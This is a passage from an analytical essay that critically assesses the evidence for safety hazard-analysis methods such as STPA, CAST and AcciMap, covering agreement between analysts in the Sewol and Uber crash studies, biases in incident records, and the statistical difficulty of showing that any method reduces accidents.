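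But the classes do not supply the causes. One way Thomas suggests to find them is to ask the engineers who know the system, which took less than 15 minutes in an example from a real project. A more rigorous option he offers is to go through the controller's responsibilities, decision rules, process model and interpretation of feedback. Someone still has to think of a specific cause, such as ice, but the procedure gives them a better prompt, which may be enough to make a difference.

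Thomas lists 14 applications, including aircraft, cars, a nuclear system and software at Google. He says that the new procedure found critical scenarios and causes that people had overlooked in every one. He acknowledges that the procedure has more rules, takes longer to teach, and may or may not take longer to carry out.

The perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems. If a careful second look at a complex system has a 99% chance of finding at least one new problem, whatever procedure people use, then 14 out of 14 such looks will succeed 87% of the time. Thomas's summary does not include the number of new scenarios in each case or how many later turned out to matter. Six of the 14 applications are MIT theses, and Thomas is an author of four others.

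Thomas says that the new procedure handled extremely complex systems better than previous attempts at STPA had. If it also found critical scenarios that those attempts had missed, then the original form of STPA was leaving out important causes. Such gaps are normal in a method that people are still improving, but they would be hard to reconcile with the handbook's claim that STPA had already found everything in every comparison.

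### Is it worse to miss a cause or to list one too many?

Supporters of STPA have a good answer to complaints about long lists, which is that a missed cause can lead to deaths, while a superfluous entry takes up only a few hours of an engineer's time. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner reason this way when they say that thoroughness is probably more important than speed for safety-critical systems.

The argument is easy to express in numbers. Let p be the probability that looking into an entry will prevent an accident that would otherwise have happened, L the loss from that accident, and c the cost of looking into the entry and acting on it. The entry is worth the trouble if:

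p × L > c

With a loss of $50 million and a cost of $5,000, p only has to exceed one in 10,000, which it would for almost any plausible scenario. The supporters are therefore right about a single entry, and an engineer who rejected the late enable signal as far-fetched would have made a bad decision.

The argument gets weaker when a team has more entries than it can investigate. Suppose a team can investigate 100 entries before the system goes into use. One method produces 400 entries, 20 of which would lead to accidents, and another produces 100, ten of which would. If the team picks 100 entries at random from the longer list, it will catch about five of the 20. With the shorter list, it will catch all ten. The longer list is better only if the team can tell reasonably well which entries matter most.

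STPA offers less help with setting priorities than some older methods. Sulaman and colleagues note that STPA has no step for ranking hazards, while FMEA has risk priority numbers. The hospital studies found serious faults in those numbers, so FMEA's advantage may be small in practice. EPRI's researchers wanted fault trees alongside STPA partly because fault trees can help engineers decide which components matter most.

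Supporters of STPA also use the argument about wasted effort against FMEA. According to Sulaman and colleagues, Fleming and colleagues objected that FMEA starts with every possible failure and can produce a very long list, whereas STPA looks only for causes that lead to a hazard. Torok made a similar point to the NRC about methods that start from individual components. He guessed that a 1,000-page analysis might shrink to 100 pages if engineers first worked out which events they cared about.

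That is a fair criticism of FMEA, but it means that neither side believes a longer list is always better. They disagree about which method has the larger share of entries worth acting on, and none of these comparisons measures that against later incidents. Sulaman and colleagues define an effective method as one that finds many relevant hazards and few irrelevant ones, but they do not count how many of their 43 entries were irrelevant.

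Confirming that each entry describes a real flaw isn't enough, because an STPA team could be right about a hundred software flaws of which only a few could hurt anyone. Torok told the NRC's advisers that software can contain faults and still be perfectly safe, because engineers can manage the effects elsewhere in the plant. The committee's chairman, Charles Brown, agreed, saying he had never seen software delivered without errors, yet the systems worked.

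Acting on a superfluous entry can also do harm. Engineers usually respond to a new scenario by adding a safeguard, such as an interlock, an alarm or a software rule, and each addition can interact with the rest of the system. For example, the automatic Park feature that locked the wheels on the icy driveway was a safeguard.

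## Do different analysts reach the same result?

One STPA team found the missing valve function at the fertiliser plant, and one found what seems to be the late enable signal at the nuclear plant. Neither success shows whether a second team with the same documents would have found the same thing. Engineers can credit the method if nearly every team would, but if only one in five would, the finding depended mostly on the people on that team, and a company that adopts STPA can't count on the same result.

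Disagreement between analysts also limits how accurate a method can be. Suppose two analysts classify the same 37 contributing factors in an accident, each factor has one correct class, and the analysts agree on 21. At most one of them can be right about each of the other 16. Even if both are right about all 21, they give at most 21 + 21 + 16 = 58 correct answers out of 74, or 78%. In general, if two analysts agree on a share *a* of their answers, their average accuracy is at most (1 + *a*) ÷ 2.

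Agreement between analysts sets only an upper limit on their accuracy, since they can agree and still be wrong. Even that limit holds only if there is a single correct answer. In the Cali crash, one investigator might class the missing lesson on duplicate identifiers as a training problem and another as a management problem. If both answers are acceptable, the disagreement doesn't show that either investigator made a mistake.

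### Scoring agreement

Researchers who test these methods often use signal detection theory, a way of scoring yes-or-no judgements that has its roots in work on radar and vision. They treat one analyst's answers as a prediction of the other's. An answer that both analysts chose is a hit (H). One that only the second analyst chose is a miss (M), and one that only the first chose is a false alarm (FA). An answer that neither chose is a correct rejection (CR). Two rates follow:

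hit rate = H ÷ (H + M)

false alarm rate = FA ÷ (FA + CR)

Suppose the two investigators place their 37 factors on an AcciMap with eight levels, from equipment up to government, and agree on the level of 21 factors. There are 37 × 8 = 296 possible placements, and each investigator chooses 37. The 21 agreements are hits. Each of the 16 disagreements produces one miss, because the second investigator did not choose the first's level, and one false alarm, because the second chose a level the first did not. The remaining 243 placements, which neither chose, are correct rejections.

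The hit rate is 21 ÷ 37 = 0.57. Raw accuracy, the share of all 296 placements on which the two investigators agree, is (21 + 243) ÷ 296 = 0.89. Two people who placed the factors at random would average 0.78, because each would leave most levels empty for any given factor. The false alarm rate also makes agreement look better than it is, for the same reason. Even if the investigators disagreed about all 37 factors, it would be only 37 ÷ 259 = 0.14.

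The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four counts:

MCC = (H × CR − FA × M) ÷ √((H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M))

The coefficient is +1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing. Here it is (21 × 243 − 16 × 16) ÷ (37 × 259), or 0.51, which is much lower than 0.89.

The coefficient still depends partly on the grid. If the AcciMap had 16 levels and the investigators again agreed on 21 factors, the score would go up:

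| | Eight levels | Sixteen levels |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 21 | 21 |
| Misses | 16 | 16 |
| False alarms | 16 | 16 |
| Correct rejections | 243 | 539 |
| Hit rate | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| False alarm rate | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Raw accuracy | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Some of this increase is justified, because two people are less likely to agree by chance when they have 16 options. But the coefficient would rise just as much if nobody ever used the eight extra levels. A method that offers analysts many implausible options therefore gets a slightly better score than it should.

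### Four analyses of one ferry disaster

The South Korean ferry Sewol capsized in April 2014. *A Systemic Analysis of South Korea Sewol Ferry Accident*, by Kee, Jun and colleagues, maps the disaster with AcciMap and reports that more than 300 passengers died and 399 people faced criminal charges. Several other teams also analysed the disaster, so researchers could compare the findings without running an experiment.

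*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compares four published analyses of the same accident, two using AcciMap and two using STAMP. The causes in the two STAMP analyses overlapped by 65%, and those in the two AcciMap analyses by 38%. The overlap between a STAMP analysis and an AcciMap analysis was as low as 8%. Filho and colleagues suggest that a more structured method such as STAMP can help analysts produce more reliable results.

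That may be true, but the comparison has only one pair of analyses per method. Two teams can agree because they used the same method, or because they read the same official report, went to the same university or think alike. With ten pairs per method, these other influences would tend to even out.

The percentages also depend on who does the matching. An earlier conference paper, *Four studies, two methods and one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2017), gave 61% for STAMP and 31% for AcciMap. STAMP's figure is about 30 points higher in both versions, but one of the figures changed by seven points, presumably because the researchers matched or divided some causes differently. Potts and colleagues also had difficulty deciding when two hazards were the same. Even when the matches are settled, the percentage depends on how overlap is calculated. Two lists of 30 causes with 15 in common overlap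 by 50% if we divide by the length of one list, and by 33% if we divide by the 45 different causes across the two lists.

The 8%, which Filho and colleagues treat as a measure of validity, is a poor one because neither method is an independent standard for judging the other. A STAMP analyst might write that the coastguard lacked feedback about the ship's cargo, while an AcciMap analyst might write that the crew overloaded the ship. Both entries concern the same problem, but a researcher could reasonably decide not to count them as a match.

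Low overlap is evidence against claims that a method finds every cause. *System theoretic safety analysis of the Sewol-Ho ferry accident in South Korea*, a thesis that applies CAST to the disaster, claims to have identified a "complete set" of systemic causes. Two complete and correct sets would overlap by 100%. The two STAMP analyses that Filho and colleagues compared overlapped by 65%, so at least one must have left out real causes or included false ones, unless the gap comes entirely from wording.

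Their 2017 paper adds that each analyst's recommendations reflected their focus and knowledge. This is more worrying than the overlap in causes, because a ferry regulator acts on the recommendations. If two teams explained the capsizing differently but both told the regulator to check cargo weights before departure, passengers would be equally safe with either report.

### What do analysts disagree about?

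The Sewol teams worked separately and may have used different facts. In a thesis on AcciMap, Branford sought to avoid this by having several people independently analyse the same accident using guidelines she had written. Their results had similarities, but each differed from all the others and from those of AcciMap experts.

Branford also found that some of the differences had no effect on the meaning of the analysis. Others did, but changes to the procedure could have removed them. The rest were important and arguably unavoidable, because they came from steps that require judgement or leave room for error and differences in interpretation.

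The car on the icy driveway gives an example of each. If one analyst writes "the wheels locked" and another writes "the tyres lost their grip", the difference doesn't matter. If they put "no test on ice" at different levels because the guidelines don't say whether testing belongs to engineering or to company management, a better guideline would solve the problem. They may also disagree about whether the crash happened partly because the regulator did not require such a test. No guideline can settle that, because the answer depends on what the manufacturer would have done under a different rule.

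Readers of many published AcciMaps cannot find out where such differences came from. *‘Remixing Rasmussen’*, by Waterson, Jenkins and colleagues, reviewed 26 AcciMap studies published between 2000 and 2015. Fifteen did not explain how the analysts had built the diagram, so another team could not repeat their steps.

### Thirty analysts and the Uber crash

On 18 March 2018 in Arizona, an automated Volvo operated by Uber hit and killed a pedestrian who was wheeling a bicycle. The crash has become a standard test case for accident analysis, partly because so much information about it is public. Stanton (2019) used it to compare eight methods in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, written for the RAC Foundation, a British transport research charity. The journal article on this comparison, *Models and methods for collision analysis*, judges the methods on systemic, theoretical, methodological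 and practical criteria and recommends AcciMap for investigating road collisions.

An experiment on the same crash favoured CAST instead. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) compares AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet, a newer method that links contributing factors to the tasks people and machines were carrying out. Thirty safety and human factors professionals in Queensland analysed the crash with all three methods at each of two one-day workshops, four weeks apart. The researchers checked each person's two analyses for consistency, then compared the second-round analyses of ten experienced participants with one another.

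The researchers gave participants a list of contributing factors for each method, so the participants did not have to look for causes themselves. For AcciMap, participants placed 37 factors on eight levels and drew links between them. For CAST, they received a finished control structure with 14 control and feedback mechanisms. They assigned 17 factors to these mechanisms and classified each factor as a type of control or feedback failure. For AcciNet, they assigned 35 factors to 19 tasks and classified them.

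| | AcciMap | CAST | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same analyst four weeks later: mean hit rate | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Same analyst four weeks later: mean Matthews coefficient | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Different analysts: median hit rate | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Different analysts: median false alarm rate | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Different analysts: median Matthews coefficient | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

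The researchers had set 0.8 as the lowest acceptable hit rate, and none of the methods came close. The most surprising result is in the top row. When people analysed the same crash again after four weeks, little more than half of their answers matched their first attempt. Differences in career or opinion can't explain this, because each person's answers were compared with their own earlier ones. Some of the changes may have been improvements, since everyone received a second round of training. If so, the first analyses were less accurate than the second, which is a concern for a company that commissions only one.

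Different analysts agreed with each other significantly more when they used CAST. The paper suggests that practitioners consider CAST for this reason, particularly if they work alone or in small teams. It gives a plausible explanation for the result: the control structure represents the system well, and the list of failure types is simple.

### Did CAST have the easier task?

CAST's lead looks different when we separate the two steps of each method. These are the median hit rates between analysts:

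| | AcciMap | CAST | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: placing the factors | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Step 2: drawing links (AcciMap) or classifying (CAST, AcciNet) | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

AcciMap and CAST scored almost the same in the first step. Most of the difference between them came from the second step, in which AcciMap users had to decide which of 36 other factors each factor was connected to, while CAST users had to choose a type of failure from a list.

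The low score for links is a weakness of AcciMap, because the links are supposed to show how decisions in an office contributed to a death on the road. The same people also did poorly at reproducing their own links, with a mean hit rate of 0.36. CAST users were not asked to draw connections between causes, so we can't tell whether they would agree more about them.

CAST users also had fewer factors to deal with, 17 compared with 37 for AcciMap. Each analysis lasted an hour, which allows about three and a half minutes per factor for CAST and just over a minute and a half for AcciMap. Analysts who get tired and rush the last factors will probably be less consistent. A fairer experiment would use the same factors for every method, or at least the same number, and allow the same time per factor.

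The statistics also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Ten analysts form 45 pairs, but the paper counts 90 comparisons for each method because it compares every pair in both directions. Swapping the two analysts exchanges misses and false alarms but leaves the Matthews coefficient unchanged, so every coefficient in this comparison appears twice. Removing the duplicates would halve the test statistic and still leave a significant result. But the remaining 45 pairs are not independent, since one unusual analyst would affect nine of them. The gap between 0.49 and 0.31 may well be real for these ten people and this crash, but we would need more analysts and more crashes to know whether it is typical.

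The participants, whom the paper's abstract calls expert analysts, were experts in safety but not in the methods. Before the training, only two of the thirty rated their expertise in CAST as medium or high, and eight rated their expertise in AcciMap that way. They practised each method in small groups for 30 minutes, on the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, before using it alone. Leveson could fairly repeat her complaint about tests on beginners, and the paper calls for a comparison among highly trained analysts.

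But the researchers also made the task easier by supplying the factors and the diagrams. They acknowledge that agreement would have been lower if people had drawn their own control structures. In a real investigation, investigators first disagree about which facts count as causes and which organisations belong in the diagram. One might include the state government that allowed Uber to test on public roads, while another might leave it out. So professional CAST investigators could agree more than these beginners did because they know the method better, or less because they have more to decide.

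### Comparing analysts with experts

In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021) compared answers from analysts using AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet with a reference analysis by experts. They used the same procedure as the later reliability experiment. All three methods scored similarly and moderately well, but Hulme and colleagues did not consider the results satisfactory. CAST produced better agreement between analysts in the later experiment, but it had no similar lead in accuracy here. This may be because CAST's simple categories led people towards the same answers, including some that the experts had rejected.

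An expert's analysis is a debatable reference set for scoring participants, as the unavoidable differences Branford describes suggest. If a second expert would agree with the first on only 70% of the factors, a participant who agreed on 60% would have done nearly as well as another expert, even though 60% looks like a poor score. Researchers could measure how often experts agree by having several of them analyse the accident separately before anyone else does.

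For STPA, the closest equivalent is *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors and Ergonomics* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022), which compared STPA with two other methods for finding risks in advance. Analysts use EAST-BL to examine broken links in the networks that connect people and tasks. They use Net-HARMS to look for risks in individual tasks and for further risks that emerge across the whole system. Participants used the methods on two occasions, and the researchers compared the participants' results with each other and with an expert analysis.

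STPA produced the longest list of risks. All three methods had weak to moderate reliability and validity, and none of the differences between methods was significant. This is some evidence against the idea that STPA's longer lists are also more accurate, although the experiment was small and could easily have missed a real difference. It tested whether people repeated their own results, not whether different people agreed, so we can't infer from it how many other STPA teams would have found the valve problem at the fertiliser plant.

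STPA did better in another comparison. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and colleagues (2023) applied four methods to an invented workplace with hazardous manual work and scored each against a benchmark analysis. STPA had the highest hit rate, the second-lowest false alarm rate and the highest Matthews correlation coefficient.

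However, each method had only one analyst, so the best score could be due to the method or the analyst. When the thirty participants in the Uber experiment repeated the first step of CAST, the hit rates of the most and least consistent people differed by 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. With individual differences that large, we can't learn much about the four methods from one analyst each.

### Is individual agreement the right standard?

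A defender of these methods could say that the experiments test them in a way nobody should use them. Investigators normally work in groups, question the people involved and revise their diagrams several times. On this view, a method succeeds if it helps the group understand the system better, whether or not two analysts working alone for an hour would choose the same boxes. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* partly supports this view, noting that questions of reliability and validity apply more naturally to tools that measure one particular variable than to methods for analysing how a whole system works.

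Dallat, Salmon and Goode compared participants' Net-HARMS results with an expert analysis in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*. Participants did poorly individually, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled their analyses. Subject matter experts then examined the false alarms, which were risks that participants listed but that were not in the expert analysis, and thought they might be credible. If so, the expert analysis was incomplete, and participants were marked down for finding real risks that were missing from it. Two of the three researchers had also written the expert analysis, so the study depends more than it should on whether participants think like the researchers.

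*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns against relying on pooled analyses, because combining several unreliable ones may add real causes but also adds false alarms. Whether false alarms increase depends on how the group combines its lists of causes.

Suppose an accident has 20 real causes, and there are 100 other factors that seem plausible but played no part. Each analyst independently lists any given real cause with a probability of 50% and any given irrelevant factor with a probability of 10%. Five analysts work separately and then combine their lists:

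| What the group keeps | Real causes, out of 20 | Irrelevant factors, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One analyst's list | 10 | 10 |
| Anything that at least one of the five listed | 19 | 41 |
| Anything that at least two listed | 16 | 8 |
| Anything that at least three listed | 10 | 1 |

Keeping every factor that anyone listed adds many irrelevant ones. If the group keeps only the factors that at least two people listed, it finds far more real causes than a single analyst would, with slightly fewer irrelevant factors. Any two of these analysts would still share only about six of the 20 entries on their lists, a hit rate of 0.3. Individuals can therefore agree much less than the participants in the Uber experiment did and still produce a good result together.

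Combining several analysts' lists works only if the analysts make different mistakes. If five analysts meet in one room and the most senior speaks first, they may all copy the same error. No way of combining their lists will add a problem that none of them knows about, such as wheels locking on ice.

Low agreement between individuals doesn't make a method useless. But if the group's result is what matters, different groups should reach similar results, and researchers can test whether they do. In *An evaluation of the formalised AcciMap approach for accident analysis in healthcare*, Igene, Johnson and Long (2021) divided 15 patient safety practitioners from Scotland's health service into three teams of five. The teams analysed a case from an American hospital in which staff took a 67-year-old woman for an invasive heart procedure intended for another patient. Everyone received the same timeline,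 without the original analysis. After an hour of training with Branford's guidelines, each team had two hours to produce an AcciMap and recommendations.

The teams found some of the same contributing factors, but others differed, and so did their recommendations. One team drew 15 links between factors, another 21 and the third 31. They agreed more about what happened close to the patient than about failures in the organisation. This is a problem because people mainly use AcciMap to find causes higher up. The sample was only three teams of beginners and one case, so we can't tell from it how much experienced teams would differ. But the results suggest that working in a group isn't enough to remove the disagreements.

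How much agreement between analysts matters depends on what the organisation wants from the analysis. A hospital that wants its staff to think about how patients get mixed up might learn more from three different AcciMaps than from three identical ones. But if it can make only two changes this year, it has a problem if each team would choose a different two. Researchers who count causes across hundreds of accidents need even more agreement, because an apparent rise in poor supervision could be the result of a new person doing the coding. A regulator such as the NRC, whose staff had no criteria for judging an STPA, would also want to know whether a second team would have reported the same flaws.

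Supporters who cite the nuclear plant or the fertiliser plant as evidence for STPA are judging an analysis by whether it contained the right answer, so they can't dismiss accuracy as the wrong standard when other analyses turn out badly. If the real benefit is that groups learn, supporters should measure learning, for example by checking whether staff who took part in an STPA later notice more hazards than colleagues who spent the same time in a HAZOP. If the benefit is finding the cause, someone could give the fertiliser plant's original documents to ten new STPA teams who haven't heard about the fire and count how many list the seal gas valve.

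## Why are incident records a weak test?

Giving ten new STPA teams the fertiliser plant's documents would show how often a team finds the seal gas valve. But the result would still depend on how one fire was investigated and written up. Most tests of whether analysts using a method would foresee real accidents depend on such records. Researchers can correct some of the faults in these records, but a few would remain even if every company reported every incident honestly.

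### Investigators find what they look for

When Hollnagel and Speziali (2008) surveyed alternative investigation methods for Sweden's nuclear regulator in *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*, the country's nuclear industry had used a single method, MTO (Man, Technology, Organisation), since the 1990s. Investigators using MTO are supposed to give human, technical and organisational factors equal attention. This is sensible, but it makes their reports a poor test of Rasmussen's claim that people at every level contribute to accidents, because almost every report will contain an organisational factor if investigators have to look for one. In an industry where investigators stop once they find the broken part, the reports would seem to refute Rasmussen even if the accidents had exactly the same causes.

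*What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight investigation manuals to identify the accident model in each. All eight used what the paper calls complex linear models, a family that includes the Swiss cheese model. The causes that investigators identified with these models typically became the specific problems to fix. A researcher who scores STPA against reports written with such manuals is therefore comparing it with the work of investigators who followed a rival model.

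The way investigators think about accidents can greatly change a method's score. Suppose that each of 100 accidents involved one faulty part and one missing piece of feedback. Investigators who think in chains of failures record 95 of the faulty parts but only 20 of the missing pieces of feedback. An FMEA that identified every faulty part and nothing else would cover 95 of the 115 recorded causes, or 83%. An STPA that identified all the missing feedback and nothing else would cover 20, or 17%, even though each analysis identified half of the 200 actual causes. If the investigators had used CAST and recorded 20 of the faulty parts and 95 of the missing pieces of feedback, the scores would swap.

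The same STPA score can mean different things depending on how the incidents were investigated. If the investigators were looking for broken parts, their reports can't be the reason STPA did well, but the reports easily could be the reason if the investigators used CAST, which is based on the same accident model as STPA.

Other things besides the accident model shape an investigation. Earlier research had pointed to cognitive and political biases, and Lundberg and colleagues (2010), in *What you find is not always what you fix*, argue that the factors in modern accident models affect investigators too. Investigators have deadlines, budgets and managers, just like the operators whose decisions they examine. Reiman and Rollenhagen, in a paper on biases in safety management, add that major accidents have proved people's models of safety wrong, but only until somebody explained the accident in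 hindsight as fitting an existing model. Theories other than STAMP also have this flexibility.

Researchers could avoid much of the problem by using uninterpreted evidence, such as cockpit recordings, computer logs and the positions of valves. Two groups of coders, each using a different accident model, could list the causes separately, and the researchers could report coverage against both lists. But Rae, Provan, Aboelssaad and colleagues (2020) write in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* that researchers almost always have to study accidents through data that investigators have already filtered. Even raw data depend on what the designers thought worth measuring. The operators at Moerdijk, for example, had no display of how fast the reactor's temperature was rising.

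### Many incidents never reach the record

Suppose hospital staff make 100 dosing mistakes a month and report 5% of them. The hospital introduces clearer labels, which halve the mistakes, and at the same time runs a campaign that raises the reporting rate to 20%. Reports rise from five to ten a month, so the labels seem to have doubled the mistakes. Rae and colleagues list treating the frequency of reported events as the frequency of events among the common misuses of data in safety research.

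Missing reports can distort coverage because people don't report at random. A random tenth of the dosing mistakes would give roughly the right coverage with a wider confidence interval, even though a simple count would be too low. But a nurse is more likely to report the wrong tablet in a cup than a check that a colleague skipped, because she can see the tablet. If a hazard analysis is good at foreseeing skipped checks, the hospital's reports will contain little evidence of that.

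Reports can also leave out part of what happened. In *Evaluation of construct and criterion-referenced validity* (2020), Australian researchers looked for such gaps in a new near-miss reporting form by checking it against interview data. The average hit rate was high, so the form captured most of what the interviews contained. The form also had a high predictive value, meaning that the interviews confirmed a large share of its content. The researchers concluded that the form had strong criterion validity, and also strong construct validity because it fitted the systems view of how accidents happen.

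This is encouraging evidence that a good form loses little of what people know about a near miss. It doesn't help with near misses that nobody noticed or reported, since those have neither a form nor an interview. The fit with the systems view also has a drawback. A form with a space for management decisions will collect more of them than one without, so researchers who use the results to test a systems model will face the Swedish problem again.

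The best protection is a second source that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as infusion pump logs or an observer on a hospital ward. As with the two lists of risks at the warfarin clinics, the overlap between the two sources also gives a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing from both, and that estimate tends to be too low.

### The records contain no uneventful days

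One explanation of the Cali crash is that the crew did not cross-check what they had typed into the flight computer. The accident report does not show how many other crews skipped the same check that day and landed safely. Rae and colleagues, drawing on earlier writers including Hollnagel, even argue that studying an accident cannot show what was unusual about it.

Invented numbers show what the missing flights could contribute. Suppose crews had skipped the cross-check in 30 of 50 navigation accidents, or 60%. If crews also skip it on 60% of safe flights, the odds ratio is 1, and skipping the check does not help predict an accident. If they skip it on only 10% of safe flights, the odds ratio is:

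(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ÷ (0.1 ÷ 0.9) = 13.5

The accident reports are identical in both cases. In the second case, an airline would have good reason to insist on the check. In the first, it might do better to ask why the other 40% of accidents happened to crews who had done the check.

Airlines could put observers in the cockpit to measure how often one pilot checks the other's screen on ordinary flights, matched with the accident flights for route, aircraft and weather. Crews may be more careful when observed, which would make the check look more important than it is. Recorded flight data would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't show whether one pilot looked at the other's screen.

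Comparing flights can't show the effect of a condition that all of them share. Another explanation on Leveson's list was the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Every crew flew without one, including those who landed safely, so the odds ratio can't be calculated. The missing standard may still have mattered, but to judge its effect researchers would need to compare flights with and without one, such as those from before and after the industry adopts it. The higher levels of Rasmussen's framework and of a STAMP control structure contain many causes like this, because every plant in a country has the same government and usually the same regulator. Observing ordinary work at those plants would therefore help least with the causes these models are best known for emphasising.

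### A hazard that engineers fix leaves no incident

In her introduction to the handbook, Leveson writes that analysts can use STPA early in development to identify unknown problems that people previously found only during operation, so that engineers can eliminate or mitigate them. If this works, the incidents that would have proved the analysts right will never happen.

Suppose two companies build the same plant and receive the same list of 100 hazards. Forty of those hazards would each cause an incident within five years if left unfixed, and so would ten hazards that are not on the list. The first company ignores the list, and the second fixes 90% of the hazards on it.

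| After five years | Company that fixes nothing | Company that fixes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents from listed hazards | 40 | 4 |
| Incidents from hazards not on the list | 10 | 10 |
| Total incidents | 50 | 14 |
| Coverage | 80% | 29% |
| Share of the 100 entries that led to an incident | 40% | 4% |

The second company has far fewer incidents, yet a researcher who looked only at its records would conclude that the analysts had missed most of what went wrong and filled their list with false alarms. In general, if the true coverage is *c* and the company fixes a share *f* of the listed hazards, the coverage that a researcher measures is:

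c(1 − f) ÷ (c(1 − f) + 1 − c)

The measured figure falls as *f* rises, so the test is biased against methods that people take seriously compared with those they ignore. The hospital FMEA results have the same weakness, but nobody can calculate how much it affects them without knowing which entries led to changes on the wards.

One way to avoid this problem is to analyse a design after the event, with analysts who don't know what happened, as in the fertiliser study. Nobody could have used the STPA team's findings to prevent the fire, so the evidence needed to test them remained. Another way is to count how often a safeguard has to act. If the plant's engineers had linked the seal gas valve to the methanator from the start, the control computer could have logged each time the valve closed after a shutdown. Each entry would show that the dangerous situation had arisen and that the safeguard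 had dealt with it. Engineers could also build the unmodified design in a simulator and see whether the predicted problem occurs, although a simulator can't produce an effect that its programmers left out, such as a reaction between ethylbenzene and a catalyst that everyone believes to be inert.

Safeguard logs don't show accidents that engineers prevented by removing a hazard altogether. A plant that stops using a flammable chemical will have no fires from it and no alarms either. To count such cases, the company has to record what it changed and why, and somebody has to judge how likely an accident would have been without the change.

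### Severe accidents are too rare to count

Accident rates are the easiest way to judge whether a method reduces harm, but comparing them requires many accidents. Suppose plants that use an older method have 2 serious accidents per 100,000 operating hours, and a new method would reduce this to 1. Researchers observe two groups of plants, one for each method, for the same number of hours.

If the new method makes no difference, each accident is equally likely to happen in either group, like the toss of a fair coin. If it halves the rate, two thirds of the accidents will happen in the group with the older method. The researchers therefore need enough accidents to distinguish a probability of 2/3 from one of 1/2. The number is approximately:

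n = (z<sub>α</sub>√(p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)) + z<sub>β</sub>√(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)))² ÷ (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>)²

Here p<sub>0</sub> is 1/2 and p<sub>1</sub> is 2/3. Setting z<sub>α</sub> to 1.96 gives the usual 5% significance level, so a method with no effect would seem to have one in one study out of 20. Setting z<sub>β</sub> to 0.84 gives 80% power, so the study would detect a real halving four times out of five. The formula gives (0.980 + 0.397)² ÷ 0.0278, or about 68.2, which rounds up to 69 accidents. Of these, 46 (two thirds) would be in the group using the older method and 23 in the other. At 2 accidents per 100,000 hours, the older-method group would need 2.3 million hours to reach 46, and the other group would need just as many.

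A plant that never stops runs for 8,760 hours a year, so 2.3 million hours is about 263 years of operation. The study would need some 26 plants in each group for ten years. It gets harder if the method has a smaller effect or the accidents are rarer:

| Change in the accident rate | Accidents needed, older method and new | Hours in each group | Years of continuous operation in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
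| From 2 to 1 per 100,000 hours | 46 and 23 | 2.3 million | 263 |
| From 2 to 1.6 per 100,000 hours | 352 and 282 | 17.6 million | about 2,000 |
| From 2 to 1 per 10 million hours | 46 and 23 | 230 million | about 26,000 |

A 20% reduction in deaths would be a considerable achievement, but at these accident rates hardly any industry could detect it. Even the figures in the table are optimistic, because the formula assumes that all the plants in a group have the same accident rate and that accidents happen independently. In practice some plants are much worse than others, and one bad company could contribute ten of the 46 accidents.

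Several companies or countries could pool their records if they agreed on what counts as a serious accident. Researchers could also count near misses, which are more common. If near misses are 100 times as frequent as serious accidents and the method halves them too, 23,000 hours in each group are enough, which is less than three years at one plant. That result is useful only if fewer near misses mean fewer deaths. Wright's railway data give qualified support to the idea that near misses and fatal accidents share causes, but a method might halve the near misses that are easy to prevent without reducing those that could have killed someone.

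Rae and colleagues accept a proxy only if it has been shown to reliably indicate the real thing. Otherwise, they would give up on the broad claim and measure the mechanism. If someone thinks a certain kind of leadership makes work safer by improving what workers know, researchers can measure the leadership and the knowledge. For STPA, they could measure whether engineers who have done an STPA analysis ask for different feedback signals in their next design. That needs far fewer hours than counting deaths, but a sceptic can still doubt whether the extra signals save anyone.

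### The method is never the only difference

Even 263 years of operation in each group would not settle the matter if the companies had chosen their own methods. Suppose half the companies in an industry are careful and have 1 accident per 100,000 hours, and the other half are careless and have 2. The hazard analysis method has no effect on this. A new method becomes fashionable, and 80% of the careful companies adopt it, compared with 20% of the careless ones. The average rates are then:

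- with the new method: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2
- with the older method: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8

The new method seems to cut accidents by a third, though it has no effect on them. A larger sample would make people more confident in this wrong conclusion without correcting it.

Timing can also cause bias. Companies often change their methods after a bad year, and a bad year is partly bad luck, so the next year will usually be better whatever they do. This could explain part of the fall in adverse events that some hospitals reported after analysing how they moved patients.

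Comparisons of two analyses on paper have a similar difficulty. Rae and colleagues point out that a method's performance can depend on whether researchers or practitioners use it, whether its inventors are among them, and whether the example is typical or was picked to suit the method. It can also depend on the time, money and information about the system that are available. Sulaman used STPA and Beer used FMEA on the same braking system, so the analyst changed along with the method and nobody can separate the two effects.

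Random allocation is the standard way to keep differences between teams from biasing the comparison. A large engineering company could take 40 similar projects, randomly assign each to STPA or HAZOP, and give every team the same number of hours and an equally good instructor. Careful and careless teams would then be spread across both groups by chance. Rae and colleagues suggest that researchers recruit as medical trials do, by announcing their programmes to industry and inviting eligible organisations to volunteer. The volunteers would probably be more careful than average, so the result might not apply to everyone, but the comparison between the methods would still be fair.

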